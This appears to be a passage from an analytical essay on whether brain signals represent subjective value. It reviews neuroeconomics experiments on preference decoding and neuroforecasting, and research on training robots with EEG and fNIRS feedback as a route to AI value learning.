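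A more skeptical interpretation is that the cells never encode an item's own value. In an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999), monkeys' OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when it was paired with a better one, and strongly to the same reward when it was paired with a worse one. Hayden and Niv think a code for relative preference explains this more simply than rescaling does. A relative preference is the result of a comparison, so something else must have supplied its inputs. Hayden and Niv also cite experiments that presented two offers in turn. Activity in several value areas tracked the value of the first offer when it appeared, and the difference in value between the two offers once the second appeared.

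The offer value cells described earlier, by contrast, respond to a juice in the same way regardless of which other juice is available. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) treats this as important support for the view that the OFC encodes the values of goods. The two findings are compatible if cells ignore the alternative on any one trial but gradually adapt to what has been on offer. An observer can undo this rescaling with enough familiar items, but can't recover an item's own value from a purely relative signal, which contains the same kind of information as a choice.

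### Choosing without computing value

People can often choose by simpler means than computing values, although a common argument for value is that nobody could compare an apple with an orange without it. Someone who needs to get across town will take a car over an orange without putting a number on either. People looking for a flat might pick the cheapest, or the one that is better on most features. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies where people could uncover the features of several options in any order. Participants tended to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, instead of adding up the features of one option at a time.

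Such rules can make the same choices as a calculation of value. In 2015 Hayden and Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, extended an old argument by Amos Tversky to show this. Take two gambles with different prizes and chances of winning. Let P be the average of the two probabilities and p half the difference between them, so that the first gamble has probability P + p and the second P − p. Define R and r in the same way for the prizes. The first gamble has the higher expected prize when

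(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r),

which simplifies to

p/P + r/R > 0.

A chooser can compare two gambles on probability and amount, find the feature with the larger relative difference (the difference divided by the sum), and pick the gamble that is better on that feature. Suppose one gamble offers a 60% chance of 5 drops of juice and the other a 40% chance of 6. The relative difference is 0.2 for probability and about 0.09 for amount, so the chooser picks the gamble with the better chance. That gamble also has the higher expected amount, 3 drops rather than 2.4. This rule always leads to the same choice as comparing expected amounts, so brain activity that tracks the feature comparisons may correlate with value even though the chooser never computes it.

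In a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objected that this works only for numerical features. Apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour, so there is no difference to calculate until the chooser works out how much each flavour is worth. He added that the argument also fails for a gamble with a price, whose value is its expected prize minus the cost. Since people trade money, work and food all the time, he thought the rule covered few real decisions.

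Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in their *Response*, answered that the chooser could look up a number for each flavour, as Padoa-Schioppa's own model does, and that the priced gamble could be rearranged as well. Write C for the average cost and c for half the difference. When the first gamble costs more, it is better if

(p/P + r/R) / (c/C) > C/(PR).

The algebra is right, and the rule avoids adding up each option. But it still relies on quantities that look a lot like value, more than they acknowledge. A table of how good apple flavour is compared with orange contains subjective values, though of features rather than whole options. The term PR is also the value of a gamble with the average prize and the average probability.

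That compromise may be close to the truth. In Perkins and Rich's 2025 experiment, many more OFC neurons responded to only one feature of the chosen drink than to both. An observer might therefore learn from a recording how much someone likes sweetness and dislikes risk, without finding any neuron that responds to the drink as a whole.

Groups of bees choose a nest site in a similarly piecemeal way. Sites differ in about twenty respects, such as size and exposure to wind, and each scout assesses only three or four of these, and does so poorly. If she likes what she finds, she recruits other bees, competing with scouts that favour other sites. The number of bees supporting a site correlates with its quality, but no single bee knows how good the site is. Hayden and Niv suggest that groups of neurons could reach decisions this way too. That would be a problem for anyone looking for a neuron that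 represents value, but less of a problem for anyone who only wants to predict choices, since counting the bees that support each site would be a good way to predict which one they are likely to choose.

### Learned policies

A brain could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In the actor–critic model, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one component called the critic learns the value of each state, and another called the actor learns how strongly to favour each action. The prediction error after each action adjusts both.

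Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A monkey that presses them at random comes to expect 2.25 drops. Pressing the second lever then gives an error of −0.25, which weakens the actor's tendency to press it, while pressing the third gives an error of +0.75, which strengthens it. As the monkey improves, the critic's estimate rises towards 3 and the errors shrink to zero. In Hayden and Niv's illustration, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four levers. An observer who took these strengths for values would conclude that the fourth lever was worthless, although it gives as much juice as the third.

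They cite a study by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) as evidence that people learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. When they then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the one that lost money. People would make this mistake if they had learned a habit of choosing the better option in each pair, but not if they had learned each option's value correctly.

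But a person could also make the mistake by learning values relative to the average of each pair, because the losing option is better than the average of its pair and the winning option is worse than the average of its own. Hayden and Niv concede that models in which values adapt to their context can explain several related effects. In either case, the same mistake might appear in a brain recording, so the recording would not reliably correct the evidence from behaviour.

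Although the actor–critic model is used to argue against value, it still needs a state value, which choices don't reveal but a recording might. To compute it, the critic has to combine juice, effort and everything else into one total. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning models presuppose a common currency for rewards in this sense, but add that the rewards need not obey all the rules economists expect of value.

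### A map of the task

Zhou and colleagues propose that the OFC represents the structure of the situation rather than computing value. On their account, it tracks where the animal is in a task and what is likely to follow, and the brain can use this map to work out value, among other things.

In one experiment, people saw a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was old or young. Whenever the age changed, they had to switch to judging the other. To do this correctly, they had to keep track of 16 situations, some of which looked identical on the screen. fMRI patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) distinguished these situations. In another study, rats followed two sequences of smells with the same rewards at each step. Their OFC neurons fired differently in the two sequences, even at points where both the smell and the reward were the same. The OFC also learns that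 two neutral cues go together when there is no reward.

The most useful evidence comes from silencing the OFC. Doing so left trained rats' choices between foods unchanged, as described earlier. But when rats had eaten one of the foods beforehand, silencing the lateral OFC disrupted the usual effect of that meal on their choices. Rats seem to need the area to work out that a familiar option's value has changed, but not to choose between options whose values they have already learned.

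Even if computing value involves this, the OFC seems to do more than compute value. Zhou and colleagues point out that animals also need it in tasks where value doesn't change, such as learning that a reward has changed in kind but not in worth. The value signals in the OFC could still be real, because the same recordings contained information about both the reward on offer and the position in the sequence, and a computer could separate the two.

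A map of expected outcomes might even be more informative than a value signal. If the woman who puts salt in her coffee has brain activity associated with expecting something sweet, she has mistaken the salt for sugar. A value signal alone would show only that she was looking forward to her drink.

Value signals are spread widely across the brain, which is a further reason to doubt that any one area controls valuation. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, point out that reward affects neurons even in the visual cortex, where it may simply strengthen responses to things worth looking at. They also compare studies of monkeys and rats in which value-related activity appeared in the ventral striatum before the vmPFC or OFC. They suggest that the brain has several decision-making systems, each with its own way of valuing options, and ask what happens when their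 valuations conflict. If one system in the man in the canteen assigns more value to cake and another assigns more to salad, a perfect recording of both would not show which one reflects his values.

### When there is no single scale

All sides in these disputes assume that an option has an overall value, whether or not the brain computes it. Walasek and Brown deny that it has one. In their view, people can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as how good someone is at teaching. Two covering values are incommensurable if there is no higher scale for weighing one against the other.

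Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two lecturers, one with a better publication record and the other with better student ratings. If only research matters, or only teaching, the choice is easy. If both matter, Walasek and Brown hold that the two can't be combined into a general "academic quality". The university can pick one criterion, or count how many criteria each candidate wins.

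Counting leads to trouble. They rank three flats on three features:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose a person compares flats on location, size and rent, and prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three. Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. No assignment of one number to each flat can reproduce these preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining rankings from several voters must break at least one of a few reasonable conditions, and the same result applies to a person combining rankings from several features. On this view, we should expect inconsistent choices from people who have no common scale of value, rather than treat those choices as errors in reading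 one.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She seems to be weighing two very different things against each other. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule could produce the same choice without any weighing. That is true of this one case, but cases with milder or worse infections would help to decide. If she ignored all risks below a fixed limit, she would refuse the treatment at the same level of risk however bad the infection was. If she would accept more risk for a worse infection, she is making a trade-off. People seem to make many trade-offs of this kind, which counts against incommensurability in its most general form.

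The argument may still hold for some of the values that matter most. Walasek and Brown stick to everyday choices and set aside friendship, dignity and freedom, where the idea of a single scale has always seemed least plausible. The brain experiments they cite on a common currency used rewards such as money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes, so the results are weak evidence about friendship or freedom.

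Philosophers have also questioned what a neural measure of value would measure. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, separates three meanings of "utility": a mathematical summary of someone's choices, the pleasure or pain of an experience, and a quantity that some part of the brain computes. Finding the third would not show that it was the same as either of the others. Petracca objects to using OFC data to define economic choice as choice between goods. He points out that real choices often mix goods with actions. Someone in a restaurant, for example, may want to handle a bottle of wine and read its label before deciding.

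Petracca also mentions that Padoa-Schioppa and Schoenbaum accepted in a 2015 dialogue that the OFC value signal is not involved when people choose on moral grounds rather than by how desirable they find the goods. This is a large exception for value learning. A woman might want a coat very much but refuse to buy it because of how the factory treats its workers. A decoder trained on OFC activity could accurately measure how much she wants the coat but miss her reason for refusing it.

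### What would defeat each claim

If people choose by comparing features, by following learned policies or by consulting several valuation systems, then no single signal in the brain represents how good each option is. The strong claim, that the brain contains a readable representation of value, would then be false, at least in its simple form. The weak claim could still be true, because recordings could reveal how much someone cares about a feature, what outcome she expects, or how good she takes her situation to be, and any of these could rule out candidate value functions. The task-structure account may even strengthen the weak claim, because beliefs about outcomes are among the things inverse reinforcement learning lacks.

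The weak claim is more vulnerable to the idea that value signals are only relative preferences that appear once the comparison is over. Recording them would then reveal only the choice, which can be observed more cheaply from behaviour. Confounds and unanchored rescaling weaken the claim by degrees because they push the likelihood ratio towards 1, but better experiments can reduce both. Preferences that people construct only when asked are harder to deal with. If a woman has no view about moving to Leeds until somebody asks her, her brain activity beforehand cannot reveal one, and her activity while she answers may change with the wording of the question.

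Incommensurability threatens a more basic assumption than either claim, that a person has a single value function. Such a function assigns one number to each outcome, so if some of her values share no scale, there is no correct function for any data to identify. A system could still learn her separate values and use brain data to tell which of them she was acting on, but it would need some other way to decide between them or would have to leave the decision to her.

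## Predicting what people want from brain activity alone

A brain recording might help predict what someone will choose, whether or not the brain represents value. To support the weak claim, the prediction has to be more accurate than chance and more accurate than what an observer could predict from the person's words and past choices. If a woman has already said that she hates liquorice, a scan that detects her dislike 60% of the time adds very little.

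The recording should also come well before the choice, because otherwise an observer could just wait to see what the person chooses. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) is concerned with choices that economists rarely get to observe, such as how much people would pay to protect a coastline. Economists can survey people about this, but people tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. Brain activity recorded while people simply look at something might be a useful check on their answers.

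Lebreton and colleagues (2009) gave some reason to expect this activity to be informative. They had people judge the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum during this task correlated with the same people's ratings of the items in a separate task, even though nobody had asked them to think about what they liked while judging ages.

### Looking at goods without choosing

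Levy and colleagues (2011) scanned 12 people while they looked at 20 goods, including CDs, DVDs, stationery and lottery tickets. A separate task, in which participants decided whether to play lotteries, had shown which parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC, a frontal area that includes the vmPFC) responded to value. Each good appeared many times over about an hour. After the scan, participants chose twice between every possible pair of goods. The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever good had produced more activity in those areas.

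*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019), which reanalysed the data, found that this prediction was right 56% of the time. For the two goods furthest apart in activity, it was right 83% of the time, but each person has only one such pair, so that figure is based on 24 choices. When participants saw a pair for the second time, they made the same choice 91% of the time, so a single earlier choice predicted the next one far better than an hour of scanning did.

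Smith and colleagues point out another problem. Every few trials, Levy's participants had to decide whether to buy one of the goods, so they may have been deciding whether to buy the others too when they were supposed to be just looking at them.

Smith and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this. Hungry volunteers looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, in an fMRI scanner. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack afterwards, but didn't know they would be asked to choose between snacks. Outside the scanner, 17 of them then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack appearing in only one pair.

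The researchers divided the brain's grey matter into about 45,000 small cubes, called voxels. For each pair of snacks, let D be the list of differences between the voxels' responses to snack 1 and to snack 2. The model is

P(chooses snack 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·D))),

where b is a constant and w gives each voxel a weight. With so many weights and so few choices, a model could fit the data perfectly by chance. Smith and colleagues therefore used a method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. It kept about 21 voxels on average. They fitted the model to 48 of a person's pairs, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

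The predictions were right 61.3% of the time. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76% and was significantly better than chance for nine of the 17 participants. It averaged 68% for those nine and 54% for the other eight. Smith and colleagues checked whether the eight had paid less attention, had weaker preferences or had moved their heads more, but none of these explained the difference.

The model was also overconfident. On average, it gave its predictions a 73% chance of being right. This average was almost the same for the nine people it could predict and the eight it couldn't, so the model's confidence could not be used to tell which group a new person belonged to. That would require checking the predictions against some of the person's real choices.

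### Accuracy that was too good to be true

An earlier version of the experiment shows that preference decoding can seem more accurate than it is. The first ten volunteers chose from 200 pairs that kept repeating the same snacks, and the model predicted their choices with well over 80% accuracy. Smith and colleagues rightly suspected that this figure was too high.

Suppose a man chooses crisps over raisins and raisins over crackers. Anyone can guess, without looking at his brain, that he will choose crisps over crackers. Among 45,000 noisy voxels, there will probably be one that happened to be active only when he saw crisps, another only for raisins and another only for crackers. The model can use these voxels to identify the snacks, and give each voxel a weight that matches its snack's place in his ranking. It then predicts the third choice correctly, but would have no basis for predicting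 choices about a snack that was missing from its training data. To rule out this shortcut, the later volunteers were shown each snack in only one pair.

In the corrected experiment, voxels outside the areas usually associated with value also helped. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues used only the ventral striatum and vmPFC. They suggest that attention and arousal also tend to rise with value, so activity related to them provides extra clues. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, using a frontal area and one involved in vision. For the weak claim, it doesn't matter where a clue comes from, but one based on attention would mislead the model about a snack that drew attention because it had a wasp on it.

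### What a scan adds to a rating

After making their choices, Smith and colleagues' volunteers rated every snack from −3 to 3. They had chosen the higher-rated snack 85% of the time in one version of the experiment and 90% in the other. This comparison somewhat overstates how well ratings predict choices, because people who have just chosen a snack may rate it highly to be consistent. Even so, the gap between 61% and 85% is large.

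A scan could be less accurate than a rating and still add to it. Smith and colleagues left that question for later work, but a rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a woman rates crisps above nuts, and ratings predict choices 85% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A scan that is right 61.3% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the two make mistakes independently, the chances that she chooses the crisps are:

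| Evidence | Chance that she chooses crisps |
|---|---|
| Her ratings favour crisps | 85% |
| Her ratings and the scan both favour crisps | 90% |
| Her ratings favour crisps, the scan favours nuts | 78% |

The best guess is crisps in every row. The scan changes the observer's confidence but never the prediction, so accuracy would stay at 85%. The scan could help more when two snacks have the same rating, which must happen often with 100 snacks and only seven possible ratings. However, people probably like two such snacks about equally, so the difference in brain activity is likely to be small too.

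### Measurement error

Webb and colleagues wanted to know why the predictions from Levy's experiment were so weak. Their neural random utility model separates the noise in people's choices from the noise in the measurements. Let vᵢ be the subjective value of good i at a given moment, which varies from one moment to the next, and let ηᵢ be noise that enters while the brain compares the options. A person chooses i over j when

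vᵢ + ηᵢ > vⱼ + ηⱼ.

If both kinds of noise follow a normal distribution, then

P(chooses i) = Φ((v̄ᵢ − v̄ⱼ)/σ),

where v̄ is a good's average value, σ measures the combined noise, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The scanner doesn't record v itself. It gives a reading

Bᵢ = a + kvᵢ + μᵢ,

where a and k are constants and μᵢ is measurement error.

Error in measuring brain activity makes results less precise when researchers use value to explain the activity, but it doesn't bias the estimated relationship. It does cause bias when they use the activity to predict choices, because the error is then in the predictor. Many of the goods with the highest readings have them partly because of random error, so people often turn those goods down. A model that ignores this error underestimates how strongly brain activity is related to choice.

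Webb and colleagues could estimate the measurement error because participants chose from each pair twice. The noise in a person's choices is new each time, but the error in the readings for that pair stays the same. If someone picks the DVD over the CD both times and the readings favour the CD, the mismatch is more likely to come from error in the readings than from noise in the choices. After a partial correction for this error, the estimated effect of brain activity on choice was about five times as large. The standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times σ, so the error made up 4.7²/(4.7² + 1), or about 96%, of the total variance. That is an upper bound, because the method assumes that the errors for different pairs are independent, and pairs that share a good also share part of its error.

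The uncorrected model greatly underestimated how much participants preferred lottery tickets with bigger prizes. Each ticket gave an even chance of winning a prize, which ranged from $10 to $30 across tickets. The model predicted that raising the prize above $10 would increase demand by only about 2% using mPFC activity, or 5% using striatum activity. Correcting for measurement error raised these predictions to about 10% and 20%, still far below the real effect. An AI system that ignored measurement error would greatly underestimate how much people care which option they get.

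A better scanner might not solve most of the problem, because only some of what Webb and colleagues count as measurement error comes from the scanner. The researchers may also have picked the wrong voxels, or a good's value to someone may have changed after the scan but before the choice, too late for any scanner to record.

Webb and colleagues also compared brain activity with two facts about each good, its price and its average customer rating on Amazon. Using the mPFC, they correctly predicted the following percentages of choices, depending on the scoring rule:

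| Evidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Brain activity, with the correction | 58–60% |
| Price and Amazon rating | 65% |
| All of these | 70–71% |

The researchers scored these predictions on the same choices they had used to fit the models, but report that the results held up when they set half of the data aside for testing. This is better evidence for the weak claim than above-chance accuracy, because the brain data added information to other evidence. But that other evidence was easy to improve on, because an Amazon rating reflects what thousands of strangers think of a CD, and a participant could have quickly said whether she liked the band.

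Someone who orders fish one Friday and steak the next may have changing tastes or may just choose noisily, and her choices alone don't show which. In the model, variation in v means she gets what she most wants each time, while variation in η means she sometimes makes a mistake. A system that could tell these apart could follow her choice in the first case and check it with her in the second. Levy's data can't separate them, because the scans came before the choices. Webb and colleagues cite studies of perception suggesting that less than 10% of the variation arises after the brain has assessed the options. If the same were true of meals, most of her inconsistency would come from changing tastes.

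### When people have a reason to lie

Ratings are a good guide to snack choices partly because people have nothing to gain by lying about which snacks they like. Suppose instead that the residents of a street are deciding whether to hire a security guard. If those who say they value the guard most have to pay the most, everyone has a reason to understate how much they value the guard. Economists have proved that no set of rules based only on what people report can always make the best decision for the group, make honesty each person's best strategy, cover the cost from the group's own money and leave everyone willing to take part.

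Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, got around this by adding a brain scan. In each of 50 rounds, they told a participant how much a shared project would be worth to her, either a low amount (up to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). They recorded her brain activity with fMRI while the amount was on the screen, and a computer later used the recording to guess whether the amount was low or high. She could report either, but if the project went ahead, she paid more tax when her report disagreed with the computer's guess.

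The guess needn't be very accurate for this to work. As a simplified example, suppose that lying saves a participant $2 in tax, but she is fined if her report doesn't match the computer's guess. If the computer is right 60% of the time, she pays the fine 60% of the time when she lies and 40% of the time when she tells the truth. Lying therefore raises her risk of a fine by 20 percentage points, so any fine over $10 makes it cheaper on average to tell the truth. At 51% accuracy, the fine would have to be over $100, and honest people would pay it almost half the time.

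Participants with low values told the truth 96.5% of the time, and those with high values 99.5%. The group got 93% of the benefit possible if everyone's values had been known. In theory, the best rules that don't use brain data would have achieved 23%.

That result is impressive, but it is little evidence that values can be read from the brain. In the main experiment, with ten people, the computer guessed correctly only 56% of the time, with a standard error of four points, so it may have been no better than chance. Participants had heard that an earlier version was right 60% of the time, received no feedback, and afterwards estimated its accuracy at 64%. Under the experiment's rules, people with high values would have had a reason to lie if they had thought it was right less than 55% of the time. Their belief in the scanner kept them honest, and nearly all the useful information came from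 their own reports.

The values were also not the participants' own, because the experimenters assigned them and displayed them as sums of money. The computer might have picked up a response to the number on the screen, and a real security guard would come with no such number. In a Caltech article about the experiment, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway. That would require a way to read values that nobody had assigned, and voters who trusted the machine.

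### Forecasting what crowds will like

Brain activity predicts the preferences of groups better than those of individuals. Averaging across people removes some of the noise from individual scans. When Smith and colleagues averaged the brain responses of 27 people, they could predict whether a snack's average rating would be above or below the median 73% of the time. But when they trained a model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, accuracy fell to 60%.

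Other researchers have used brain scans of small groups to forecast what much larger groups will do. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists studies in which activity in the ventral striatum forecast outcomes such as the popularity of songs, the success of microloans and the effectiveness of advertisements. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, used the same approach to forecast crowdfunding outcomes. They argued that some parts of an individual's decision process generalise to other people better than other parts do.

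Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested this idea with scans from two earlier experiments. In one, 32 people decided whether to fund each of 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In the other, 33 people watched the start of 32 videos and could skip the rest. The researchers then recruited 2,956 people online to choose between the projects and 992 to say whether they would keep watching the videos. They divided each online group into quarters by how closely people resembled the scanned volunteers in age, sex, education and other respects.

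Their theory is that the value of an option o to a person i has two parts:

Uᵢₒ = Vₐₒ + Vᵢₒ,

where Vₐₒ is common to everyone and Vᵢₒ is particular to that person. They expected the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum linked to early emotional reactions, to reflect mainly the common part. They expected the mPFC, which brings in memories and personal circumstances, to reflect more of the individual part. The table gives the percentage of the variation in online popularity that each kind of evidence explained:

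| Online group | Volunteers' choices | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Film projects, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

Predictions from the brain data were about equally accurate whether or not the online group resembled the volunteers. In each case, nucleus accumbens activity was a significant predictor and mPFC activity was not, although mPFC activity had predicted the volunteers' own choices. Responses were also more similar across volunteers in the nucleus accumbens than in the mPFC, as the theory predicts.

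The volunteers' choices significantly predicted popularity only for the film projects, and only in the most similar quarter. They did not significantly predict the videos' popularity even when the groups were well matched, so we can learn little from the videos about how representative a sample has to be for its choices to predict popularity. The percentages also slightly favour the brain data, because each model was tested on the same projects or videos it was fitted to, and the brain model has two predictors while the choice model has one.

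The online groups' preferences also matched real market outcomes poorly, with correlations of only 0.12 for Kickstarter and 0.24 for the videos. This does not affect the comparison between brain activity and choices, but an investor should not rely on it to predict which films will get funded.

The 2025 results used scans from earlier studies, so they confirm that those scans can forecast the preferences of new groups, but not that new scans would do so. Genevsky and colleagues put the typical sample in this field at around 30 people. With samples that small, and several brain areas and outcomes to choose from, researchers could easily find a forecast that worked by chance, and failures are less likely to be published. The successes listed above therefore make the method look more reliable than it is, though the list doesn't show by how much. Genevsky and colleagues reduced the risk of a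 chance result in their own study by choosing the brain areas in advance.

Even a completely reliable forecast of this kind would help only a little with value learning. It relies on what people have in common, which a language model can already predict fairly well, and leaves out how they differ, which is where neural data would be most useful.

These experiments all involved snacks, consumer goods, small sums of money or entertainment, and no participant had to make a moral decision or plan for old age. In *Neuroforecasting* (Dolan, 2025), Genevsky says the findings are most relevant to decisions involving emotional reactions, and Dolan lists ethical trade-offs among the cases where it is unclear whether the method would work. The forecasts used brain activity from roughly the first four seconds after a project or video appeared. That may be long enough to show that the woman who objects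 to the factory likes the coat, but not that she will decide against buying it.

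## Experiments that train AI systems on brain signals

Researchers can also use brain recordings to train an AI system directly, without first predicting anyone's choices. Most experiments of this kind follow the same loop:

1. A person watches an agent, such as a robot arm, or steers it.
2. A device records the person's brain activity.
3. A decoder turns the recording into a score, such as the probability that the person has just perceived a mistake.
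4. The score changes what the agent learns from its last action, and the agent acts again.

Training AI systems on brain signals is appealing partly because it is convenient. Few people want to rate ten thousand movements of a robot arm, and some people with paralysis cannot press a button at all. But convenience alone doesn't support the weak claim. Whether an experiment supports it depends largely on where the decoder's training labels come from. If a computer could have worked out the labels by itself, a decoder trained to reproduce them can at best match the computer.

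### Robots that learn from perceived mistakes

Most of this work uses EEG and the error-related potential, the signal that would mark the salt in the woman's coffee as a slip. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used it as a robot's only source of reward. The robot could move left, right or forward, and people directed it with hand gestures whose meaning it had to learn. After each gesture, the robot tried an action and received a reward of 0 if the decoder detected an error-related potential and 1 if it didn't. Seven people worked with a simulated robot and seven with a real one, for which they chose their own gestures. The decoder's accuracy, averaged over mistakes and correct actions, was about 90%, and the real robot learned what the gestures meant.

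This decoder was much better than the imaginary one in the canteen example. If its errors are equally common in both directions, each reading has a likelihood ratio of 9, and two independent readings that agree have a ratio of 81. The robot also learned something that only the person knew, since nobody else had decided that a fist meant "forward". But she could easily have told it, so the EEG only saved her some effort. The robot also learned the meaning of a gesture, which is very different from learning a value.

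Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), at Korea University, tried a harder task in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. (This is Suzie Kim, not the Su Kyoung Kim of the gesture study.) They trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. With a sparse reward that covered only success and collisions, the arm's success rate late in training was zero. Adding a reward from decoded EEG raised it to 39%. The success rate was 54% with a detailed handwritten reward that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

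Later that year, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the EEG counted. Let p be the decoder's probability that an observer would see the arm's latest movement as a mistake. The reward at each step was

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p),

where r_env is the sparse reward and α is the weight on the brain signal. With α = 0.3, a movement with p = 0.9 costs the arm 0.12, and one with p = 0.2 earns it 0.09.

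| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The numbers after the ± signs look like standard deviations, though Kim and colleagues don't define them or give the number of runs behind each row. They are nearly as large as possible. An average of 0.37 would have the maximum standard deviation, 0.48, if every result were either complete success or complete failure. So the arm usually either did the task well or hardly managed it.

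With so much spread, the averages mean little without many runs. The usual rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least two standard errors to rule out chance. Reaching that threshold would take about 62 independent runs per condition for the rise from 0.22 to 0.37, and about 23 for the fall from 0.37 to 0.14. Showing that the highest weight does worse than no brain signal (0.14 against 0.22) would take about 154. The best of five weights will also tend to look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. These success rates are compatible with a useful gain from EEG but can't establish one.

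The learning curves are somewhat better evidence. The researchers repeated the training at α = 0.3 with twelve decoders, one for each person in the dataset, and five runs per decoder. The arm learned faster than with the sparse reward in nearly every case. However, if all twelve comparisons used the same few sparse-reward runs, and those runs happened to be slow, all twelve decoders would look good.

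A plausible reason for the poor result at α = 0.5 is that a movement that looks harmless earns a little reward at every step, whether or not the arm ever delivers anything. A large weight may therefore make it more rewarding to drift about safely than to finish. That fits the low number of collisions, and Kim and colleagues also describe the arm as overly cautious. But *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a thesis on the earlier experiment, reports the opposite pattern. The weights in that experiment were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest did best. A developer using this method would have to find the right weight by trial and error, which requires some other way to tell whether the robot is behaving well.

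A more basic problem is that nobody was watching either arm, because both experiments replayed EEG from a public dataset of twelve people observing a different robot. The replayed recordings carry information about the simulated arm only if something matches its bad movements with recordings of perceived mistakes, and its good movements with recordings where the person saw nothing wrong. The papers describe feeding the recordings to the decoder as a stream, but they don't explain how the recordings were matched to movements. If a rule in the simulator did this, the rule determined which movements were bad, and the EEG contributed only a realistic amount of noise. The experiments would then still show how well a robot can learn from noisy feedback, but not that it can learn from a person's reactions to what it does.

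### NEURO-LOOP

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. Their system, NEURO-LOOP, uses fNIRS recordings from 21 people who either watched a simulated robot arm pick up and place a cube or steered it themselves. These recordings were also made in advance, but each was paired with the movements the person was watching or making at the time. While people watched, a computer made the arm perform well about half the time and badly the rest.

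The decoder had an F1 score of 0.67–0.72 at telling good movements from bad ones. F1 combines the share of movements labelled bad that really are bad with the share of bad movements that the decoder finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the reported F1 is an average over good and bad movements. If it covers only one kind, a decoder could score 0.67 on an even split by giving every movement that label. When the decoder had to sort movements into three grades, its score fell to 0.47–0.50.

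The arm then learned from the recorded movements as well as its own practice. Santaniello and colleagues tried using the decoder's output in several ways, and compared each with a baseline that had the same recorded movements but no brain signal:

| What the brain signal changed | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| How often the arm relearned from each recorded movement | Small improvement in most conditions |
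| The reward for the movement | Little or none |
| The action value Q(s,a) | Large improvement |
| All three together | Large improvement |

The baseline rules out the possibility that the arm improved merely by seeing more examples. The researchers also corrupted the decoder's output at random, and the improvement shrank as they added more noise. The signal helped most when the arm received it at the very start of training, and no longer helped once the arm was succeeding more than about a fifth of the time.

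It is odd that changing action values worked when changing rewards didn't. The learning algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′,a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Adding 1 to the reward r raises this target by 1, exactly as if someone had added 1 to the target itself. The difference probably comes from how much NEURO-LOOP adds. It takes the average reward, or the average action value, of the class that the decoder predicts, and scales it by the decoder's confidence. Good and bad movements may have almost the same immediate reward, because most movements of either kind don't complete the task, while their action values can be far apart. If that is right, the result says more about the size of the correction than about where a brain signal belongs in a learning algorithm. Santaniello and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that action values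 influence the arm's policy most directly.

The most important limitation, which they point out themselves, is that the labels describe how close the arm's movements were to optimal and may not match what the participant thought of those movements. According to their earlier paper on the dataset, Santaniello and colleagues built good and bad behaviour into the agents and graded how bad an action was by comparing it with the choices of ten near-optimal policies, without using participants' opinions.

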